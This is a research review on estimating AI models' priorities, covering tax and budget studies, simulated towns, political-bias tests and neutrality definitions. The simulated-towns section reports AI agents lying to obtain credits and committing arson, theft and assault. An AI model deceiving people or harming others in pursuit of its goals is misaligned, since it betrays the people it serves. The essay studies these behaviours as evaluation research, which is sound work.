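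The taxes a language model sets don't necessarily reveal its own priorities. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model set tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers. They gave the model a welfare score to maximise and showed it which earlier tax rates had scored best. The score divides each worker's utility by income, which already favours low earners, so taxes that favour them may reflect the score rather than the model's priorities. In one version, the model's taxes raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, compared with 114% for a benchmark the researchers found by searching near the model's solution.

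The setup could still help with the ministry's problem. Because Karten and colleagues know the true weights, an analyst could apply the inverse-optimum method to the model's taxes and check whether the method recovers those weights. The analyst could then remove the welfare score, report growth and inequality separately, and see which taxes the model chooses.

### Four models divide a social budget

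In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Claudia Benavides Cantos and Eduardo Garrido-Merchán had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 divide budgets of $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany among twelve areas. Each model did this six times per country, for 48 allocations in total.

The models gave pensions about a third of their usual European share (15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany) and housing about four times its usual share. They also gave less than usual to health and family services, and twice as much as usual to employment. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models' budgets reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions.

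Part of the gap arises because the two budgets cover different areas. In the European figures, nearly the whole budget goes to pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing. The models also had to fund areas such as education, the environment and justice, which left less for the areas that both lists include. The last two columns of the table correct for this by showing how spending on the five shared areas is divided among them. They use the midpoints of the European ranges and the models' Spanish figure for pensions.

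| Area | Models | European budgets | Models, five areas only | European budgets, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 40–45% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% | 31% | 32% |
| Family and children | 5.9% | 8–10% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% | 15% | 2% |

After this correction, the models no longer underfund health or family services. The shortfall in pensions shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to 1.9, while the excess for housing grows from a factor of 4.4 to 6.3. The models still favour housing and employment over pensions. The prompts may explain part of this, since they mentioned housing problems and the Spanish one also gave a youth unemployment rate of about 28%.

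Real pension spending is also a poor measure of what a government values today, because most of it pays for promises to people who have already contributed for decades. Cutting Spanish pensions from the usual European share to 15.3% of the budget would reduce them by about $100 billion a year. The models' budgets may reflect acceptance of such a cut, or they may be designs for a new welfare state that ignore existing promises. They may also answer a different question, which is where *extra* money would do the most good. Someone can want the next billion to go to housing and still want pensions to remain the largest item.

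An analyst could test these explanations by giving the model the current budget and asking it to move 1% of the total. The analyst would tell the model in one version of the prompt that pensions are legal commitments, and in another that the government is free to change them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán didn't show the models actual spending figures but suggest doing so in future work.

Differences between the models are more informative than the average gap, because all four saw the same prompts and the same list. Claude gave pensions between 24% and 26% of the Spanish budget in every run, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9% on average. This difference is too large and consistent to be noise, although it could reflect different beliefs about what pensions achieve. Other allocations varied much more between runs. DeepSeek gave health from 7% to 24% of the same budget, so a single run would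 be weak evidence of its priorities.

The study provides almost no evidence of how the models value liberty. Spending on legal assistance may protect people's rights, but a government can ban protests or censor newspapers at hardly any cost to its budget. The study can't show how the models value stability either, because the task ends with the allocation. Nobody calculated whether the proposed pension cuts would cause unrest or the jobs programmes would prevent it.

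### Simulated towns that govern themselves

A simulation supplies the consequences that a budget exercise leaves out. In *Emergence World*, the study of five simulated towns introduced earlier, agents lived with the results of their decisions for up to 15 days. In four of the towns, one model played all ten residents, and in the fifth the residents ran on a mixture of the four models. No resident was in charge, although Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, described each simulation as "controlled by a different model". Any resident could draft a proposal. If 70% voted for it, it passed and a separate administrator program carried it out.

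The table combines results from the paper by Akkil and colleagues with crime totals (punches, thefts and arson attacks) from the post announcing the study. Lies are statements that the researchers confirmed were false by checking the town's records. Most came from agents who asked for credits while pretending to have none.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies | New articles in the constitution | Gini of credits |
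|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

The crime totals aren't directly comparable because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's 183 crimes in about four days come to about 46 a day, the same rate as Gemini's 683 over 15 days. The total for the mixed town is also unclear, since the post by Akkil and colleagues gives 352 crimes but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The Gini coefficients aren't directly comparable either, because the maximum possible value depends on the number of survivors. The mixed town had three survivors, so its 0.59 is close to the maximum of 0.67. Claude's town had ten, so its 0.48 is only about half the maximum of 0.90.

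More importantly, nobody chose these outcomes. Each agent had its own goals and had to earn credits to stay alive, but the town had no goal. A Gini of 0.48 resulted from ten agents earning, sharing and begging for credits, and none of them had to decide how much growth to give up for equality. The GPT-5-mini agents all died because they neglected the actions they needed to survive, which looks more like a lack of ability than a sign that they valued life less.

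The instructions also pushed agents towards particular policies. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and every agent read that punching someone could raise its influence, although violence was a crime. On the first day, the Claude town adopted an "Inaction Tax" that took credits from stagnant agents. This is weak evidence that Claude values effort over equality, because the tax was proposed by the resource strategist, whose role description said that the economy should punish inaction. The town's original constitution also said that equality depends on contribution. The tax still needed the other agents' votes, so its adoption shows that they accepted the policy, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

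Every town had the same roles and rules, so the instructions alone can't explain the differences between them. The risk researcher broke no rules in the Claude town, while 3.6% of the risk researcher's actions in the Grok town were violations. This is reasonable evidence that the two models respond differently to the same pressures. But a model's behaviour also depended on its neighbours. Violations by Grok agents fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The Claude risk researcher, Kade, committed its only three violations in the mixed town, after another agent had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade may have valued order as much as before but expected less of it from others.

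The study measures stability through crime and survival counts, but it has no measure of liberty. Voting was compulsory and silence counted as a breach of civic duty, but the original constitution set those rules, so no model chose them. Akkil and colleagues have released the towns' logs, so an analyst could count the proposals to restrict speech, movement or property. Including failed proposals would show which restrictions the agents rejected.

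Each row of the table describes a single small town. The researchers ran each setup several times and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, but they publish figures for only one run of each. They also used cheaper versions of the models and make no claims about how the models rank. The large contrasts, such as 0 crimes versus 683, probably reflect real differences under these rules, but a gap of 0.03 between two Gini coefficients could easily come from one agent's good luck.

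### A town economy without a government

A later study, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), repeated its runs much more thoroughly. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, where the agents worked, shopped and ran some of the 762 businesses. The researchers analysed 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long, and tracked every rupee.

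They first varied the number of tourists. With 12 times as many arrivals, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each earned 3.07 times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, which could be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of prices.

The agents used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times in a typical run of 28,000 actions, so most owners probably never weighed profits against anything. The last figure alone therefore doesn't show that they put profits before workers. Regmi and colleagues propose reminding owners that they can raise wages, though they haven't run this test. If owners then raise wages, the low wages came from inattention. If they don't, a preference for profit becomes more plausible, although owners might also expect higher wages to ruin them.

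The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents in each of nine runs. About 13 days later, those agents still held 96.7% of the money. Estimates suggest that people spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Because the choice of agents was random, we can be confident that the grant had little effect on spending, but the experiment doesn't explain why. The agents may have valued security, or they may have had no reason to buy more.

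The Gini coefficient in this town is weak evidence of the agents' attitude to inequality. After two weeks, it was about 0.67 whether tourists were scarce or plentiful, and the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964, so the designers' starting distribution largely determined the result. The distribution looked less fixed in longer runs. The rank correlation fell to 0.832 and the Gini to 0.654 in four 12-week runs, and to 0.752 and 0.643 in the only 26-week run.

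Changing the model made a larger difference. When the researchers repeated nine runs with gpt-oss-20b instead of Qwen3.8-27B, keeping other conditions the same, the Gini rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and agents moved between wealth groups more often. Failed economic actions also roughly doubled, so the town may have been more unequal because the gpt-oss agents made more mistakes. The study shows that the choice of model affects inequality, but not that either model prefers more or less of it.

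The town had no government, elections or laws for the agents to change, so the study can't show how they value liberty. An analyst also shouldn't treat steadiness as evidence of a preference for stability. Prices and wages in the town hardly moved when demand rose, but that was because agents rarely changed them. To learn whether agents value stability, an analyst would have to let them protect it by giving up something else.

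### Separating beliefs from values

The most direct way to separate beliefs from values is to tell the agent what each policy does. In the budget task, the prompt could state how many households a billion spent on housing would shelter and how many pensioners a billion spent on pensions would keep out of poverty. The task then resembles a choice between packages, so the agent's guesses about policy effects matter less. But a deployed agent will often have to judge the effects itself, and this version doesn't show what it would do then.

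The analyst can also ask for the agent's forecasts and use them to interpret its choices. If the agent that split its money 67 to 33 forecasts that the growth programme is twice as effective, the two goals have equal weight under the square-root formula. If it forecasts equal effectiveness, growth has 1.41 times the weight of the other goal. The analyst should ask for forecasts in a separate session, so that the agent can't adjust them to justify its choice. Even then, the forecast may differ from the belief that guided the choice.

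Randomly varying the stated effects helps to check this. Suppose the analyst tells two agents that the growth programme is half as effective, just as effective or twice as effective as the equality programme.

| Stated effectiveness of growth programme | First agent's spending on growth | Second agent's spending on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 67% |
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| Twice | 67% | 67% |

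The agents behave identically when growth is twice as effective, but differently in the other rows. The first weights both goals equally and follows the evidence about effectiveness. The second favours growth regardless of effectiveness, which fits a logarithmic utility with twice the weight on growth.

The analyst can estimate both features at once by regressing the logarithm of the spending ratio (growth to equality) on the logarithm of the stated effectiveness ratio. If the intercept is *i* and the slope is *s*, the ratio of the weights is exp(*i* ÷ (1 + *s*)), provided that utility is a power or logarithm of results, with the same curvature for both goals. The first agent has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so its ratio of weights is 1. The second has an intercept of ln 2 and a slope of 0, so its ratio is 2. But the second agent's slope could also be 0 because it ignored or disbelieved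 the effectiveness figures. The analyst can check this by asking it to predict the results after reading the figures.

Analysts also need to run a simulated government several times, because agents in the same town influence one another and thousands of actions in one run still amount to a single observation of that society. Regmi and colleagues compared models across nine matched pairs of runs. With the test they used, nine pairs that all differ in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0039. Five such pairs give 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so an analyst needs at least six pairs even when they all agree.

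To study one model's priorities, the analyst should have it run the government while a fixed second model plays the citizens in every run. The government would need powers that affect liberty and stability, such as the emergency law described above. The analyst could then vary the law's stated effect on unrest between runs and record when the governing model adopts it. With the weights used earlier, it should adopt the law once the law cuts the risk of unrest by more than 0.83 percentage points (0.25 ÷ 0.3). If it waits until the cut reaches 5 percentage points, it is treating each of the 5 lost liberty points as worth one percentage point of risk.

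## Comparing the result with tests of political leaning

An analyst who finds that the ministry's agent gives up a lot of growth for equality might expect it to answer political questions like someone on the left. Researchers have tested many language models for political leaning, meaning where a model's answers or texts fall on an ideological scale or relative to parties. Such a test can support or cast doubt on an estimate of the agent's priorities, but it can't supply a tradeoff rate.

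### What the two axes measure

The Political Compass, a popular online test, lists 62 statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion and personal freedom. The respondent picks one of four answers to each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian, according to the Russian news report *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026).

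The economic axis comes closest to the ministry's tradeoff between growth and equality, because it sets redistribution against free markets. It also covers trust in corporations and the freedom to own and trade, so a right-wing score may reflect a concern for liberty as well as growth. The social axis roughly sets liberty against order. But supporting adoption by same-sex couples, as all the models in Antipov's report did, doesn't show how much unrest a model would accept to keep protests legal.

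Even two ideal axes couldn't fully describe an agent's priorities, because four metrics have three independent tradeoff rates and two axes can determine at most two of them. Suppose two agents both value a one-point cut in the Gini index at 0.2 points of growth, and a one-point cut in the risk of unrest at 6 liberty points. They would get the same score on both axes, even if one valued a liberty point at 0.06 points of growth and the other at 0.6. Only the agent with the lower value would accept a package that adds 2 points of growth and lowers liberty by 10 points.

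### Why a label doesn't fix a rate

The label "left" covers a wide range of rates on the economic axis too. Suppose a test contains ten statements in favour of redistribution, and two agents expect the policies to reduce growth by between 0.01 and 0.10 points per Gini point. An agent with a rate of 0.15 and an agent with a rate of 0.5 would both agree with all ten statements and get the same score. In the choice between packages A and B, where a Gini point means giving up 0.167 points of growth, the agent with a rate of 0.15 would choose A and the other would choose B. A third agent with a rate of 0.02 could get the same test score as these two if it believed that redistribution doesn't reduce growth.

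A single left–right score loses still more information. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 issues. The main dimension in the answers ran from liberal to conservative, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also conclude that one axis isn't enough. They found that closed models scored much higher than open-weight ones on cultural progressivism. An analyst interested in taxes could easily mistake cultural progressivism for a view on equality.

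### From fixed answers to written text

Early studies gave models surveys written for people. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American public opinion, and in 2024 David Rozado gave conversational models 11 political orientation tests. According to Stray and colleagues, such studies often find that models neither score zero on these tests nor match the opinions of a human population. They add that nobody has argued that either benchmark is neutral.

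Also in 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models' answers to the Political Compass can change when the models don't have to choose one of the listed options. A model that picks "agree" when forced to choose may write a balanced essay when it can answer freely. Estimates of preferences based on forced choices have the same problem, which led many researchers to study written answers instead.

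Fixed-choice tests can still give very stable results. In July 2026, Unslop.run, a small lab that builds detectors for AI-written text, gave the Political Compass to 16 models. Antipov reports that each model took the test 30 times in its standard form and 30 times with the statements reversed. Fifteen models consistently landed in the left-libertarian quarter. Repeated runs varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points on a scale that extends to ten, and neither reversing the statements nor shuffling them changed the results much. This makes it unlikely that the models were just agreeing with whatever they read. Röttger's objection still applies, because every version forced a choice. Antipov also warns that the test lacked full scientific rigour.

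Grok 4.5 was the exception. In half of its runs it supported free markets and agreed that taxes on the rich were too high, and in the other half it took the opposite positions. Its average was slightly left of centre, which matched neither half. The answers within each run were consistent, so an analyst who ran the test only once would have found a clear leaning and had no reason to doubt it.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 models head-to-head on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 evaluations. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions,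 participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. Participants' own politics can't easily explain the perceived Democratic slant, since members of both parties saw it.

The Washington Post asked six models political questions in June 2026 and counted how often each gave arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

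| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in all its other answers. Arya's result is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, markets it as a conservative model.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports milder bias in the company's own models. The test used about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were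 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

A low score on this evaluation doesn't mean that a model is politically centrist. Three of the five faults are unrelated to which side the model favours, and the final score doesn't show which side that is, so a model that lectured conservatives could score the same as one that lectured liberals.

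### Near the centre in Sweden

The largest recent study outside the United States seems to contradict the American results. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write in Swedish about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, and three framings, which produced 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text from "only pro" to "only con", and the researchers converted these labels to scores from +2 to −2. They then compared each model's average score with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals.

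The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but no difference in distance remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as evidence that most models sit near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender. Grok scored +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03.

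But the method makes models look more moderate. The "neutral" prompts asked for texts such as an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive answer. No model wrote mostly against any neutrally framed proposal. The five models other than Grok wrote in favour of two politically opposed proposals, averaging +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. A model that mildly supported every proposal would look moderate in almost any country, because the proposals come from both left and right.

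The distance measure has a similar effect. The researchers coded the parties' positions as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party had the fewest strong opinions. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Its distances from the parties ranged only from 1.52 to 1.78, and the Social Democrats and the liberal Centre Party were nearly tied for closest.

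Testing each proposal together with its opposite would separate a model's leaning from its tendency to agree. Suppose a model scores +0.8 on adopting the euro and +0.6 on keeping the krona. Half the difference, 0.1, is its leaning towards the euro, and the average, 0.7, is its tendency to support whatever it is asked to write about. The Swedish study provides good evidence of how models differ from one another, since they all received the same prompts, but its party distances are much weaker evidence of where the centre is.

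### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what the models had to do, where the questions came from and who judged the answers.

| Study | Task | Country | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unslop.run | pick one of four answers | none in particular | the test's scoring | 15 of 16 left-libertarian |
| Westwood and colleagues | answer political questions | United States | 10,007 Americans | nearly all seen as left-leaning |
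| Washington Post | answer political questions | United States | newspaper's left–right sorting | 7% to 80% left-only answers |
| OpenAI | answer prompts with varied slants | United States | GPT-5 thinking | low bias scores |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | write essays, speeches and posts | Sweden | Gemini 2.5 Flash | mostly near the centre |

The task given to a model appears to affect the result a great deal. OpenAI's models mostly produced balanced text in the Swedish study but one-sided arguments in the Washington Post's test. The two studies used different versions of the model, so the task may not explain the whole gap, but a request for a policy brief leads to more qualifications than a direct question does. Small changes in wording can also matter. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had Qwen3-32B imitate Chilean voters who had rated themselves on a numbered left–right scale, then compared which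 proposals divided left from right among the imitations and among the real voters. The correlation was −0.44 when the prompt gave only the numbers and 0.41 when it also labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right".

The country matters because whether an agent is on the left depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose a typical American would give up 0.1 points of growth to lower the Gini index by one point, and a typical Swede would give up 0.3. An agent that would give up 0.2 would be on the left in the United States and on the right in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models in a similar American study were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that political context helps explain the difference. Fixed-choice evidence from Denmark falls in between. A study led by Stephanie Brandl, described in the University of Copenhagen's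 *Researchers* (2026), used a Danish candidate test and placed popular models in the centre or to its left.

### Do models that favour equality also lean left?

Fish and colleagues compared political leaning directly with a tradeoff between equal pay and revenue. On their work-assignment task, a litmus score near 0 means that the agent favours equal pay. They averaged the scores of models released before 6 May 2025 by provider, then compared these averages with the user ratings of political slant from Westwood and colleagues. Gemini models favoured revenue most, followed by Claude, while OpenAI's older models and Grok strongly favoured equality. Users tended to see a stronger Democratic slant in models from providers whose models favoured equality more.

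The comparison covers only four providers, so a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the two measures were unrelated, they would rank four providers in the same order one time in 24. The two measures also don't fully agree. Grok 3 Beta's litmus score of 0.03 is slightly below the average of about 0.05 for OpenAI's three older models, but users saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

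The provider averages also hide large differences between models from the same provider. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.33 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.03, a gap as wide as the one between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had by far the lowest competency score, 0.71, so its apparent preference for revenue may partly reflect poor work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only Claude model in the task released before the cutoff, so Anthropic's position is based on one model.

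In Fish and colleagues' comparison over time, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had litmus scores between 0.00 and 0.07, while GPT-5 scored 0.23 and GPT-5 mini 0.21. OpenAI's bias scores fell with GPT-5, so both measures changed. The change in litmus scores is probably real, because GPT-5's reliability score of 0.77 implies a standard deviation of 0.23 across its 18 runs, and so a standard error of about 0.05 for the average. But its runs tended towards extreme allocations, so the average may not describe a typical run. OpenAI's score also has no direction, so a lower one doesn't show that GPT-5 moved to the right.

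Later results fit the pattern for Gemini but not for Claude and GPT. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had by far the highest litmus score, 0.69, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the fewest left-only answers in the Washington Post's test. Claude 4.5 Opus favoured equality almost completely, with a score of 0.01, while GPT-5 was less extreme at 0.23. Yet the later Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-only answers about half as often as GPT-5.5.

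Fish and colleagues conclude that litmus scores predict an aspect of a model's character outside the test. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that the two measures may be related across providers. A stronger study would compare individual models and use only economic topics, since most political questions have nothing to do with pay. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more in practice because models from the same provider aren't fully independent.

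### Where a lean comes from

The cause of a lean affects what an analyst can infer from it. If the lean comes from the text that models learn to predict, it may appear in many kinds of behaviour, including budgets and work assignments. Rozado found that base models, which have learned from text but have had no training as assistants, wrote somewhat more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones. Bruinsma and colleagues found similar profiles for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, whose developers are American, Chinese and French. Shared training text would explain this, but developers may also have copied one another's methods or trained models on one another's outputs. The Unslop.run study suggests that the lean comes from Reddit and academic papers, but it didn't test this.

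Further training also plays a part. In Rozado's comparison, the same asymmetry was stronger in conversational models than in base models. People who rate answers during training may prefer left-leaning ones, or they may reward politeness and caution in ways that happen to favour those answers. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because developers change many things when they turn a base model into an assistant.

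Developers can also set the direction deliberately. The Washington Post found that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public views, although it leaned left more often overall. The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention on certain topics. Grok's positions on gender in the Swedish study fit that reading, but neither study examined how xAI trained it. The study by Westwood and colleagues provides direct evidence that instructions matter, since a simple request for neutrality reduced the slant users perceived, especially among Republicans. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and adding instructions on political balance to the prompt it sees before each conversation.

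Such policies can weaken the link between the political views a model expresses and the choices it makes. A developer can train a model to present both sides of a question about taxes without changing how it divides money or work. The ministry's agent might write a balanced essay on inequality and still give up half a point of growth for each one-point drop in the Gini index.

A model's factual beliefs may also put it closer to one party. According to The Decoder, some right-leaning positions in the Washington Post's test conflict with the scientific consensus, so a model that follows the evidence would look left-leaning on those questions. But this can't easily explain the whole lean. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon rather than whether the climate is changing, and still found that the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more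 popular with liberals. Support for a carbon tax still depends partly on beliefs about its effects, whereas the ministry's packages state their effects outright.

### What neutrality would mean

In July 2025, the White House required government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI. Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration didn't explain how to define or measure ideological bias. Developers have therefore used their own definitions, and the same models can rank differently under different definitions.

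Anthropic tests whether a model helps both sides equally well. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers had similar depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores show little sign of following the litmus scores, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are eight points apart here but both scored 0.23 on the equality task. A model can also do well on this measure and still lean one way by default. In the Swedish study, all six models usually argued for whichever side of a proposal they were asked to support, whatever they wrote when given no direction.

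Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that requiring a model never to change anyone's political views would backfire. A model trained this way would have a reason to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

Stray instead proposes *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial question, the model should give the answer that wins as much approval as possible from each side while winning the same share from both. In the later study, Stray and colleagues define this as the most balanced point on the efficient frontier, which is the set of answers where neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling. Without the frontier, an answer that everyone dislikes equally would count as neutral.

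Stray and colleagues tested this with responses to 200 questions based on Reddit posts. Participants rated their approval, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
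| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers were almost perfectly balanced, but they were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues, because other answers pleased both sides more. The two-paragraph answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 issues. On average, each side's approval of them was less than a tenth of a point lower than its approval of an answer written for that side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points out of 100. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that school vouchers did not have two sides because their supporters were wrong.

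The equal-approval standard gives no special protection to a view that is right but unpopular with one side. Stray and colleagues respond that they apply the standard to disputes about values, and they expect that having to satisfy opposing sides will also encourage accuracy. The result also depends on which people the researchers survey, so a response that is neutral in the United States may not be neutral in Sweden.

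The ministry's agent has a harder task because it must choose one package, whereas in an essay it could describe both sides. The ministry could extend Stray's rule to that choice. Suppose 80% of people who put growth first and 30% of those who put equality first approve of package A, while 35% and 75%, respectively, approve of package B. If 60% of each group approves of a compromise with 2.5% growth and a Gini of 0.33, the rule selects the compromise. The compromise is halfway between A and B on both metrics, so an agent with a constant tradeoff rate would never strictly prefer it to both. An analyst who saw the agent choose the compromise might conclude that the agent's priorities were unstable, even though it was following a stable rule about public approval.

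## Checking whether the inferred priorities predict other behaviour

The ministry wants to know what its agent will do on work that the analyst hasn't tested. Suppose the analyst inferred from the packages a tradeoff rate of 0.2 points of growth per Gini point. That figure is useful only if the agent applies a similar rate when it divides a budget, answers a minister's open question or drafts a tax reform.

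The easiest check is to fit weights to some of the package pairs and predict the agent's answers to the rest. A harder check is to predict its answers in a different format, such as free advice instead of listed answers. The hardest is to predict what the agent does when acting on a priority takes effort or sets back its own task.

The easiest check is whether the inferred utilities predict held-out choices, and for language models they do so well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and policy proposals. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and domain.

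Easy comparisons, like the earlier one between a kayak and an asteroid strike, can inflate this figure. Suppose 80 of 100 held-out pairs are so lopsided that every rate between 0.1 and 0.4 predicts the same answer. An analyst who gets those 80 right and guesses on the other 20 will score about 90% without knowing where in that range the agent's rate lies. The analyst should therefore report accuracy separately for the close pairs.

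### When the format changes

In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025) studied whether models rank values differently when the response format changes. Their system, ConflictScope, generates scenarios in which two values conflict, then compares how models rank the values when they pick from listed actions with how they rank them when they reply freely. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the models shifted from "protective" values, such as harmlessness, to "personal" values, such as user autonomy, once they no longer had to pick one of two answers.

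This is the closest evidence on how models value liberty, and it suggests that multiple-choice tests understate how much models defer to people's own choices. For example, when a test describes a user who wants a risky fasting plan, a model might pick "decline, for the user's safety" from a list, yet write the plan with a few warnings when a user asks for it directly.

But the shift may come from developers training models to help users, rather than from a concern for autonomy, because in an open-ended conversation a user is asking for something. An analyst could test this with requests that limit someone else's freedom, such as a manager asking for software to read employees' private messages. A model that values autonomy should hesitate to help, unlike one that mainly does what users ask. Even a clear result would only cover individual choices, and a model that respects those could still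 accept a ban on protests.

Giving a model a ranking in its instructions doesn't reliably make its choices match that ranking. Mahajan and colleagues report that in the ConflictScope study, such instructions improved agreement with the intended ranking by about 23% for three values but only about 4% for six. In their own study, they gave each model its own stated ranking of 16 values. The models' choices in dilemmas often moved further from those rankings, and consistently did so in the Claude family.

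Weights estimated from questionnaires can also fail to hold in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts estimated how three models weigh their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment, once from 15 choice tests and again from three games about shared resources. The prompt disclosed the partner's strategy, so the models didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

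All three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's in the choice tests, but in the games they put almost all of that weight on their own payoff and also gave less weight to the environment. When the researchers used the test results to predict the last round of each game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. Estimates from one game were somewhat better at predicting behaviour in the others, which suggests that the ministry should test its agent on tasks that resemble the job.

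The estimated weight on equality was close to zero in both the tests and the games. The method can detect concern for equality, since models told to care only about equality had estimates of about 0.98 in the games, out of a maximum of 1. The result also suggests that even splits in dictator games may not reflect a dislike of inequality. An agent that values a dollar equally no matter who receives it is indifferent between all divisions of a fixed sum, so it might still split the money evenly.

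Results from ordinary conversations are also mixed. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked models' values using nearly 44,000 chat questions, each of which gave a model the chance to express two different values. The rankings sometimes predicted behaviour on new questions, but not consistently.

### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models put more effort into work that brings about an outcome they prefer. The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

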